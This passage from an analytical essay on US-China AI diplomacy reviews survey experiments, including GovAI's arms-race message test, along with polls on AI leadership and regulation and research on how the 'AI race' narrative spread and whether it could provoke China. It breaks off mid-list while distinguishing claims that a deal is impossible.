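Hostile language may therefore make a deal easier to approve at home but harder to get from the rival. A hawk is the better negotiator if the main obstacle is the US Senate, and a dove is better if it is Chinese suspicion. If China believes it is behind in AI, it might also react like the respondents who imagined themselves as the weaker side. A small American concession that left the gap in place would then achieve little, whoever offered it. However, the respondents were Americans imagining a Russian leader, and Chinese officials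 may not judge Trump in the same way.

### Chinese audiences

Xi doesn't face competitive elections, but Chinese citizens also react to broken threats. In 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe published two survey experiments conducted in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of government inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force.

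Vague threats, by contrast, raised approval even when the government did nothing afterwards, a combination Weiss and Dafoe call *bluster*. Approval also rose when the government presented restraint now as a step towards success later. Tough language therefore need not commit Chinese leaders to act, as long as they don't specify the consequences. An American official who reads such language as a commitment will overestimate how much Beijing has ruled out.

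In a 2018 study, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston described a hypothetical crisis in which China backs down to Japan over disputed islands, and gave different respondents different government explanations for the decision. The government could reduce public disapproval by, for example, appealing to China's image of itself as a peaceful country or accepting United Nations mediation. Beijing already wants the UN to lead on governing AI, so Chinese leaders might find an agreement that mentioned the UN easier to defend at home than one that Washington appeared to have dictated.

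In survey experiments on the US-China trade war, which used hypothetical outcomes based on the real negotiations, Chinese respondents judged their government both by its reputation for resolve and by how the outcome would affect the economy. A Chinese leader who made a concession on AI could therefore point to what China got in return, such as a tariff cut.

Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise their government, even in an anonymous survey. If everyone exaggerates their approval by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out when two groups are compared. But people are more likely to hide disapproval than approval, which would make the penalty for a broken threat look smaller than it is. Applying the results to AI is a bigger problem, because the islands are a nationalist cause with a long history and few Chinese citizens are likely to feel as strongly about model testing.

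Chinese and American citizens may also react differently to the same message about a race. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024), in *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, ran parallel experiments in China and the United States on how a possible shift in power affects support for freer trade between the two countries. They expected people in the rising country to favor cooperation more than people in the declining one, because the rising country will have more influence over the rules, and their results supported this. If the finding extends to AI, telling both publics that China is catching up would make it harder to win support for a deal in America than in China. But AI safety differs from trade, since a country might want limits on a technology precisely because it is losing its lead.

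### Three messages about an AI arms race

None of the experiments described so far mentioned AI. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race messages directly in a survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults and selected 2,000 of them to match the population, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, gives the results.

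All the respondents read an opening sentence which said that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing else. The other respondents read one of three short continuations:

- The *nationalist message* said that some military and technology leaders wanted much more government investment to keep the United States ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
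- The *war-risk message* said that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The *common-humanity message* used the same description of the danger but ended with Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and added that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

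Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages. Examples of cooperation included joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

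The full answers are in GovAI's *Appendix B*. The table below combines the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers for both agreement and disagreement. The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know.

| Message | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence only | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
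| War-risk | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common-humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

Zhang and Dafoe found only that the war-risk message reduced support for military investment. The nationalist message did not increase support for the investment it recommended, and none of the messages had a detectable effect on support for cooperation.

#### What the 27% measures

The war-risk message reduced the share of people who agreed with military investment by about 3 percentage points, from 49.4% to 46.1%, and increased the share who disagreed by 6 points. GovAI reported that the message decreased agreement "by 27%", which could be misread as a drop of 27 percentage points or as a quarter of supporters changing their minds.

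GovAI didn't define the figure, but it can be reproduced from the published answers. "Strongly agree" counts as 2, "somewhat agree" as 1, neutral as 0, and the two kinds of disagreement as −1 and −2. People who answered "don't know" are assigned the overall average. On this scale, the control group averaged about 0.61 and the war-risk group about 0.45, which is 27% lower before rounding.

The percentage decrease depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers ran from 1 to 5, the averages would be 3.61 and 3.45, and the decrease would be less than 5%. The shift of about 0.17 points is more useful, and it is small on a scale that is four points wide.

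Even this small effect may be partly luck. Testing three messages on two statements gives six comparisons with the control group. If none of the messages had any effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The common-humanity message adds to the doubt, because it contained the same paragraph about accidents and escalation as the war-risk message but hardly changed average support for investment. Either Musk's sentence about a world war produced the whole effect of the war-risk message, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled the warning in the common-humanity message, or the war-risk result was due to chance.

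The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects in the other direction. With about 500 people in each group, the shares who agree can easily differ by six points by chance. Agreement with cooperation was 2.6 points lower in the group given the nationalist message. That is the direction one would expect if race framing reduces political room, but the difference could also be due to chance.

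#### Support for both policies

Respondents' views on military investment were almost unrelated to their views on cooperation with China. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05 across all respondents, on a scale where −1 would mean that people who favoured military investment opposed cooperation in exact proportion and 0 would mean no linear relationship. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and many evidently saw no conflict between arming against China and working with it.

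The war-risk message made the two policies look slightly more like alternatives. The correlation was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*, though both numbers are close to zero. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to communicate the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-off, and suggested testing longer messages, such as newspaper opinion pieces or videos.

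These answers suggest that people can support military AI without rejecting cooperation, and that a president could promise to stay ahead of China and still find an audience for a safety agreement. Otherwise, every successful argument for investment would reduce support for a negotiator. But the statement about cooperation named no specific concession. People who accept "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages" may object when they learn that it means letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

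#### One message and years of repetition

The control group also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compares different additions to a race story and can't measure the effect of race framing itself. Measuring that would require some respondents to read about the same technology and investments without the race, and perhaps others to read about two countries facing a common danger. The common-humanity message comes close to partner framing, but it followed the same opening sentence about an arms race.

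The results could also understate or overstate the effect of real political messages. Voters hear for years from presidents, company executives and news programmes that America must beat China, and this repetition might gradually change what they take for granted in a way that one paragraph in a survey can't. The respondents had probably heard about competition with China before the survey, in which case one more message would add little even if the earlier ones had been influential. On the other hand, they answered immediately after reading, with nobody arguing the opposite case, so any effect may be gone in a week.

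In 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release, AI was also a remote subject for most people. About one in eight of GovAI's respondents answered "I don't know" to each of the two statements. Barely formed opinions should be easy to change, which makes the weak effects more surprising. Americans have since had much more experience with AI, so people shown the same messages today might hold firmer views.

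Later tests have not settled the matter. Informal experiments on internet forums, with about 40 participants, are too small to do so. Yujin Zhang and Gary Ziwen Zu use a more ambitious design in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster. They describe a technology, such as AI or electric vehicles, and ask respondents whether their government should restrict or encourage its use. They vary how advanced the technology is and whether it comes from the respondent's own country, a friendly one or a competitor.

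Zhang and Zu's pilot had only 199 participants, all in the United States. Respondents favoured domestic technology, which averaged 3.5 on the response scale whether or not it was advanced. Advanced technology from a competitor averaged 2.6. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to rivalry, because the table of averages shows friendly countries 0.3 points ahead of competitors, while the regression shows competitors ahead. Zhang and Zu planned full surveys of 2,200 people in each of the two countries. These should give a better estimate of how people treat a rival's AI products, but they vary where a technology comes from and don't test the effect of what leaders say about a race.

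## Opinion polls on leading in AI and on cooperating with China

In 2026 polls, more than half of Americans said the government regulated AI too little, and more than half wanted the United States to cooperate with China. About three-quarters thought it at least somewhat important for the country to lead the world in AI. A president could therefore cite majority support for almost any AI policy, but how much they can do without losing public support depends on which goal people put first when the goals conflict.

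### How many Americans want to lead

*What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in late June, asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Overall, 43% said it was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The gap was wider by age, with 56% of people aged 65 and over choosing one of those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

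An earlier survey seems to show a much more competitive public. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 members of the research organisation's American Life Panel, conducted in spring 2025. RAND funded the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Respondents rated the importance of US leadership in developing and using AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). About 37% answered 10, and 72% answered 6 or more. RAND concluded that the public saw AI as a contest the country must win.

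The RAND and Pew results are similar when counted the same way. RAND's 72% includes people who answered 6, one step above the middle, who probably have more in common with Pew's "somewhat important" group than with the 43% who gave a stronger answer. Including the "somewhat important" group would raise Pew's figure to 77%, while counting only the 9s and 10s would lower RAND's to just under 45%. In both surveys, a little over four in ten Americans care a great deal about leading, and another 34% in Pew's and 27% in RAND's care to some degree.

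RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader, and the answers were nearly identical, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing 6 or more. People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND inferred that this worry comes more from general views of China than from views of AI. If so, a better relationship with Beijing might reduce it more than explaining the technology would, though a correlation in one survey is weak evidence for that.

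More Americans also think China leads in AI than think the United States does. In the Pew survey, 36% said China was more advanced and 12% said the United States was, while a third weren't sure. This perception could matter in negotiations, because Americans who imagined themselves as the weaker side in the Arctic experiments rarely wanted to return a rival's gesture.

### When voters have to choose

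Change Research, a polling company, asked 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026 to choose between stricter AI rules and protecting the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive of stricter rules than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz does not name a client for the survey.

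In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. But a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development.

The margin for safety varies a lot with the drawback that a pollster attaches to it. Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness, presented slower development as the drawback of keeping safety rules. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did much the same in its question about independent safety standards for AI companies. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) asked respondents to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation.

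Two other pollsters mentioned China. A Fox News poll, described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. RMG Research asked the toughest version of the question in a poll published by Napolitan News Service (2026). In March, it asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader".

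| Poll | The argument against caution | Chose caution | Chose speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Speed keeps the US ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Less innovation | 59% | 25% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China might become the leader | 43% | 33% |

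Mentioning China isn't enough to shrink the majority, since Fox's respondents still chose caution by four to one. But Fox didn't tell them that caution would give China the lead, whereas RMG told its respondents almost exactly that. The Rutgers margin is fairly narrow even though that poll didn't mention China, perhaps because "strict" regulation sounds more drastic than keeping safety rules. The polls also differ in date and sample, so the comparison is rough.

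The best way to isolate the effect of wording is to vary it within one survey, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes close to doing this. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters and usually paired each policy with the strongest objection to it. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and so has an interest in finding high support, but even the lowest figure was a clear majority.

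RMG's 43% is also more consistent with Change Research's majority than it seems, because about 24% of RMG's respondents picked neither risk. Among those who picked one, 57% thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, so a pollster who pressed everyone for an answer could easily have reported a majority for that view.

Support weakens when the choice is about slowing down. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% agreed that AI is developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). A few weeks earlier, a Politico poll had asked whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind. Respondents split, even though 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

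### Why the answers seem to conflict

If 100 voters all want their country to lead in AI and all want safety rules, a pollster who asks about the two goals separately will find 100% support for each. A pollster who makes them choose might find 60 for the rules and 40 for the lead, even though nobody has changed their mind and the 40 still want rules. Separate ratings show what people want when they don't have to give anything up, while forced choices show which goal they would keep. But forced choices hide how close the decision was, and they may impose a choice that people don't think they face, for example because they believe that safe products sell better.

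Most of the forced choices also describe rules that the United States would adopt alone. A negotiated limit would bind China too, which should make it more attractive to anyone worried about falling behind. But Americans have been sceptical that China would comply. In a poll published by mid-2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative advocacy group, found that 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

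Distrust of China hasn't turned Americans against agreements in principle. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements* shows that in September 2023 they broadly favoured joining a hypothetical agreement to limit military uses of AI. People who like the idea of a deal but doubt the other party might accept one that inspectors could check. None of these polls asked about inspections, so the public's view of them is unknown, even though they are the most important part of any limit on development.

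### Views of China

*As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 57% of Americans favoured "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China, while 40% preferred to limit the growth of its power. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), they rated China at 39 on average, up from 26 in August 2024. An Ipsos poll described in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) found that Americans largely saw China as a rival seeking global dominance but still wanted strong trade with it.

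Trump's softer language about China during his second term can explain at most part of the warmer ratings. Democrats' average rating rose by 16 points, compared with 11 for Republicans, and Democrats rarely take their opinions from Trump, so something else must have changed their views. His words may have had some effect on Republicans. But among those who identify with his MAGA movement, presumably the people most likely to follow his lead, 63% still wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans favoured cooperation.

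A later survey shows what each party might want from a deal. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,022 adults for *Survey of American Public Opinion on China* from 25 September, the day after the White House summit, to 5 October. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*, a majority of Democrats called cooperation on shared challenges such as arms control a very important goal, while Republicans wanted to stay stronger than China. Both parties thought it very important to avoid a military conflict. An incident channel should be easy to defend to both, because it lowers the risk of an accidental war without changing the balance of power. A shared ceiling on AI development would be harder to defend to Republicans if it looked like accepting China as an equal.

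Americans' general support for cooperating with China may not extend to AI. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* describes a June 2025 poll for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, which found fairly broad support for cooperation on diplomatic issues but included no questions specifically about AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in early 2026 how AI would affect relations between the two countries, only 5% expected a positive effect.

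### Seven countries, and polling in China

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,036 in China, to choose between proposals for regulating AI. The survey company Dynata interviewed them online in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals. A proposal aimed at people's safety or at innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied at the national or international level. These features were combined at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one mattered by itself.

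Across all seven countries, aiming at safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win. Whether the regulation was national or international mattered about a quarter as much. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. It had the least support in China and the United States, whose governments would have to make the most important AI agreement. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

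This doesn't mean they would oppose a deal. Respondents weren't told which countries would take part or whether a rival would accept the same rules, and an American might dislike a world regulator but like a warning line to Beijing. Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and across the whole sample even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint, so here too people preferred one option without rejecting the other.

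Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to habits in using rating scales, so they rely mainly on the forced choices, which don't let respondents approve of everything. Polls in China are most useful in this form because they can show which of two permitted options people prefer, especially when the government has no obvious favourite. The preference for national rules doesn't match Beijing's support for UN leadership on AI, which suggests that respondents weren't simply repeating the official position. But Chinese officials also defend national sovereignty, and some respondents may have had that in mind.

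High levels of agreement in China are much harder to interpret. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that support in China for a global leadership role was nearly universal in spring 2025. People might give that answer because they believe it, because they have heard little else, or because they don't want to tell a stranger anything different, and a pollster can't tell which. Online panels can also be unrepresentative. Only 11% of Dynata's Chinese respondents had low incomes and 46% were in the highest education group, and the weighting corrected for education but not for income.

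Even a perfect poll of Chinese citizens would not measure the views of the officials whose cooperation Xi needs. His government can also decide how state media describe an agreement after he signs it.

In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from decision support to weapons that kill without human approval. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, including China and the United States. Trump and Xi would therefore risk little at home by publishing the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen. But people who saw more risk in AI generally were more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr et al. suggest that some of them think their own army needs dangerous technology, so frightening the public about AI may not build support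 for restraint.

### Whether politicians need to care

Many people who answer these polls don't have firm views. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents in the Chicago Council's July 2026 survey said they didn't know enough about AI to weigh its risks against its benefits. People who have never thought about a question can still choose "support", and pollsters count their answers the same as an activist's.

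Campaigners often say that AI will decide votes. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI, paid for a poll in which AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology, and called the matter "a vote-moving issue" (Jones, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, 2026). In a January 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, listed in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. But that question mentions only one issue, and voters in an election also have to consider prices, immigration and the candidate's party.

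Voters do not seem to have punished Republicans for the government's perceived neglect of AI safety, which suggests that the issue decides few votes. In early October 2026, most voters thought that neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Yet a few weeks earlier, voters had trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). In April, Fox News (2026) had found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. A politician could conclude from these figures that there is little electoral danger in ignoring the majority who want stricter rules, and perhaps little in signing a modest deal with China.

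These polls did not survey legislators, who act on what they believe voters want. A Republican senator also has to win a primary, and 61% of Republicans identify with the MAGA movement, most of whose members want to limit China's power. He might vote against a treaty that most Americans would accept because he believes, correctly, that supporting it would hurt his chances of renomination. Democratic legislators can more easily support cooperation with China, since 72% of liberal Democrats and 64% of the party's moderates and conservatives favour it. Some are still hesitant, as Senator Blumenthal's doubts about an AI channel showed.

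## Studies of who calls AI a race, and who calls a deal impossible

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI and doubt that China would honour an agreement, but polls can't show where they got those ideas. Researchers have studied how the idea of a race appears in news articles, speeches, advertisements and lobbying papers, but they have done much less work on the idea that a deal is impossible.

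Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), gave an early warning about race talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished an actual race to develop AI from the story that one is under way, and thought either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They saw some basis for the story, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Their five-page paper is an argument about risks and doesn't measure how common race language was.

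### How often people describe AI as a race

For *Mainframes* (2020), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between governments or companies, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". They then sorted the uses by whether they were meant to explain the world, motivate a change or criticise the frame itself.

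The number of articles that used the race frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. China published its national AI plan two years later, so the peak can't have been a reaction to it. Most writers used the frame to explain rather than to motivate a change. Among Americans, people in the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense used it to motivate a change most often. Outside the United States, members of the French and Russian governments did so most often. Chinese officials may have used such language just as often in Chinese, which the search would have missed.

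*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources in the United States, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It compared the competition frame with three others, about killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, equal to about 1.4% of the number of articles that mentioned AI. In 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. But more than 95% of the articles that mentioned AI used none of the four frames.

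Both the ranking and the low percentage depend on the search rule. Imbrie and colleagues searched by computer for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "rivalry", "battle" or "competition". That would catch a press release about competition between two AI software firms but could easily miss a senator's speech about beating Beijing. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) supplied 509 of the 1,702 occurrences, and the articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation, so a good part of what they counted was probably business rivalry. Their data also end two years before ChatGPT's release.

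Who repeats a description of AI may matter more than how often it appears overall. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers consistently described AI as a journey that somebody wins, while campaigners and academics switched between many different descriptions. Audiences probably remember a consistent story better, but Stone's sample can't show which speakers were persuasive.

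### How technology companies used the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *When the Chips are Down*, an April 2026 paper with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China. Lu tells much of the same history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing congressional testimony, company filings, advertisements and interviews. These examples are good evidence that companies made the argument, but they can't show how often companies made other arguments.

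Lu's history begins in 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited the same threat when they asked for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, recommended increasing that budget five-fold and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment.

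After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, senior officials in the Biden administration became concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's advisers later rejected the idea that AGI was close. To them, winning the race meant getting most of the world to use American technology.

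People who talk about winning the AI race can want opposite policies. Anthropic argued for tighter controls on chip exports so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips and wanted to sell more of them to China, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A count of race language would put both companies in the same category.

Companies have been more united in citing the race as an argument against regulation. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Transformer, OpenAI's March 2025 submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including those on data centres and copyright.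 Abiri notes that Google's submission described a "global AI competition" in which policy decisions would determine the outcome. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

A company can profit from a true claim, and Lu accepts that some of these speakers believe what they say. Palantir and Scale AI won large defence contracts in the years when they were warning about China, but the Pentagon might have bought their software anyway. CSET's researchers found that senators and defence officials used the frame as well as companies, and Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that most Washington think tanks have also adopted a winner-takes-all view. CSET itself appears in Lu's history. Its researchers warned that arms race dynamics could inhibit cooperation,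 while several of its former staff helped design the 2022 export controls on chips.

### Whether talk of a race could start one

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him. Lu adds that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The argument for this has four premises:

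1. Chinese policy did not originally aim to win a race to superintelligence.
2. Chinese leaders hear Americans say that there is such a race.
3. They infer that the United States has hostile intentions.
4. They respond by racing.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

#### What China was aiming for

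Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke defend the first premise in an essay for The Wire China. They find no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. Most of China's influential policy advisers, they write, doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods probably won't be enough to reach it. The government has concentrated on getting businesses to adopt AI, partly to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

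Lu reports similar evidence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through the whole economy and did not give one country a decisive weapon. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably require.

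Other authors think the language of rivalry is accurate. Williams (2025), then at a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quotes Xi as calling the contest the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". He writes that the Chinese Communist Party has built its economic agenda around dominance in the field, and that the stakes are too high for either country to relent. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and the other between the superpowers.

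Both sides can be right, because they are mostly describing different contests. Xi's words and the 2017 plan are good evidence that China wants to lead in AI and sees the United States as its competitor, but poor evidence that it plans to reach superintelligence first. A speaker who says only that "China is racing" doesn't specify which contest they mean, so an official may prepare for the wrong one.

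Even the narrower premise needs some qualification. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, includes a cautious promise to explore paths to general AI, and a secret programme would not appear in published plans. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is the main reason for China's restraint, a better supply of chips could end it regardless of what American speeches say.

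The word "originally" is also questionable. Lu writes that American fears of losing an AI race took hold after China's 2017 plan, and Williams describes American policy since 2022 as a response to Xi's ambition. If public statements can provoke a rival into racing, Chinese statements may have provoked the United States first.

#### What Chinese leaders hear and infer

The second premise is hard to doubt, since American leaders talk about the race constantly and in English. The best evidence about the effect of this talk comes from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in summer 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan's first line announces a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

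That remark suggests that American language may weaken the Chinese officials and experts who would support an agreement, rather than anger a leader into ordering a race. Chinese language can weaken their American counterparts in the same way. But this is one person's remark, which Lu reports through an American, and the speaker was not describing what Xi or his colleagues thought.

The third premise has a strong rival explanation, which is that Chinese leaders could infer hostility from American export controls alone. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses make each other harsher, until a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. On this account, China would react in much the same way to a politer president who kept the same controls.

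Words may still affect how Beijing interprets the controls. A ban on selling advanced chips could be meant to keep them out of Chinese weapons or to keep China weaker in general. If the president who signs the ban also says that America must dominate AI, Chinese officials have more reason to believe the second explanation. But the US government has also let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Chinese officials who care more about actions than words will have noticed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats that decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

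#### Whether China has responded by racing

The fourth premise has the least evidence. China has responded to American pressure, and *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, 2026) describes incentives for Chinese policymakers to push harder to make their own chips. But a country wants its own chips for phones, cars and missiles as well as for superintelligence. According to The Wire China, when Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024, the government put more effort into adoption.

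The first and fourth premises are also in tension. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, but the researchers who worry most about this talk say China was still not racing to AGI in 2025 and 2026. If such talk were a strong provocation, it should have had some effect by now.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that the superintelligence version of the story spread only after 2022, that Chinese labs were short of chips, and that Chinese leaders who doubt AGI is near have little reason to race for it. Those leaders might react suddenly if they changed their minds. But these replies make the argument hard to test, because they can explain any amount of Chinese restraint. The argument is most defensible as a warning about what could happen once Beijing takes superintelligence seriously.

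#### Whether there is a prize

Critics of race language also question whether anyone can win. Two legal scholars writing in Lawfare point out that military AI has no finish line and that knowledge of AI quickly leaks and spreads. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) reports that the most popular model in the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, and that recent Chinese models were within a few percent of the leading American ones at release.

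People who expect a decisive lead can accept all of this. According to what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", a lead becomes permanent only after AI systems take over most AI research, because the leading country then improves its systems faster than anyone else can. Frequent changes of leader before that point are poor evidence about what would happen after it. In the restraint example from bargaining theory, this is a disagreement about how much a country gains by racing while the other holds back, and improving the tone would not settle it.

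### Different reasons for calling a deal impossible

Nobody has made a comparable count of negotiability claims. CSET's researchers had no category for statements about agreements, so their figures can't show whether senators, executives or generals most often call a deal with China hopeless. People who do so may be making any of these claims:

- *China does not want a deal.* This is about Beijing's preferences.
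- *A deal could not be verified.* This is about inspection technology, and it applies to American promises as much as to Chinese ones.
- *China would cheat.* This is about what Beijing would do after signing.

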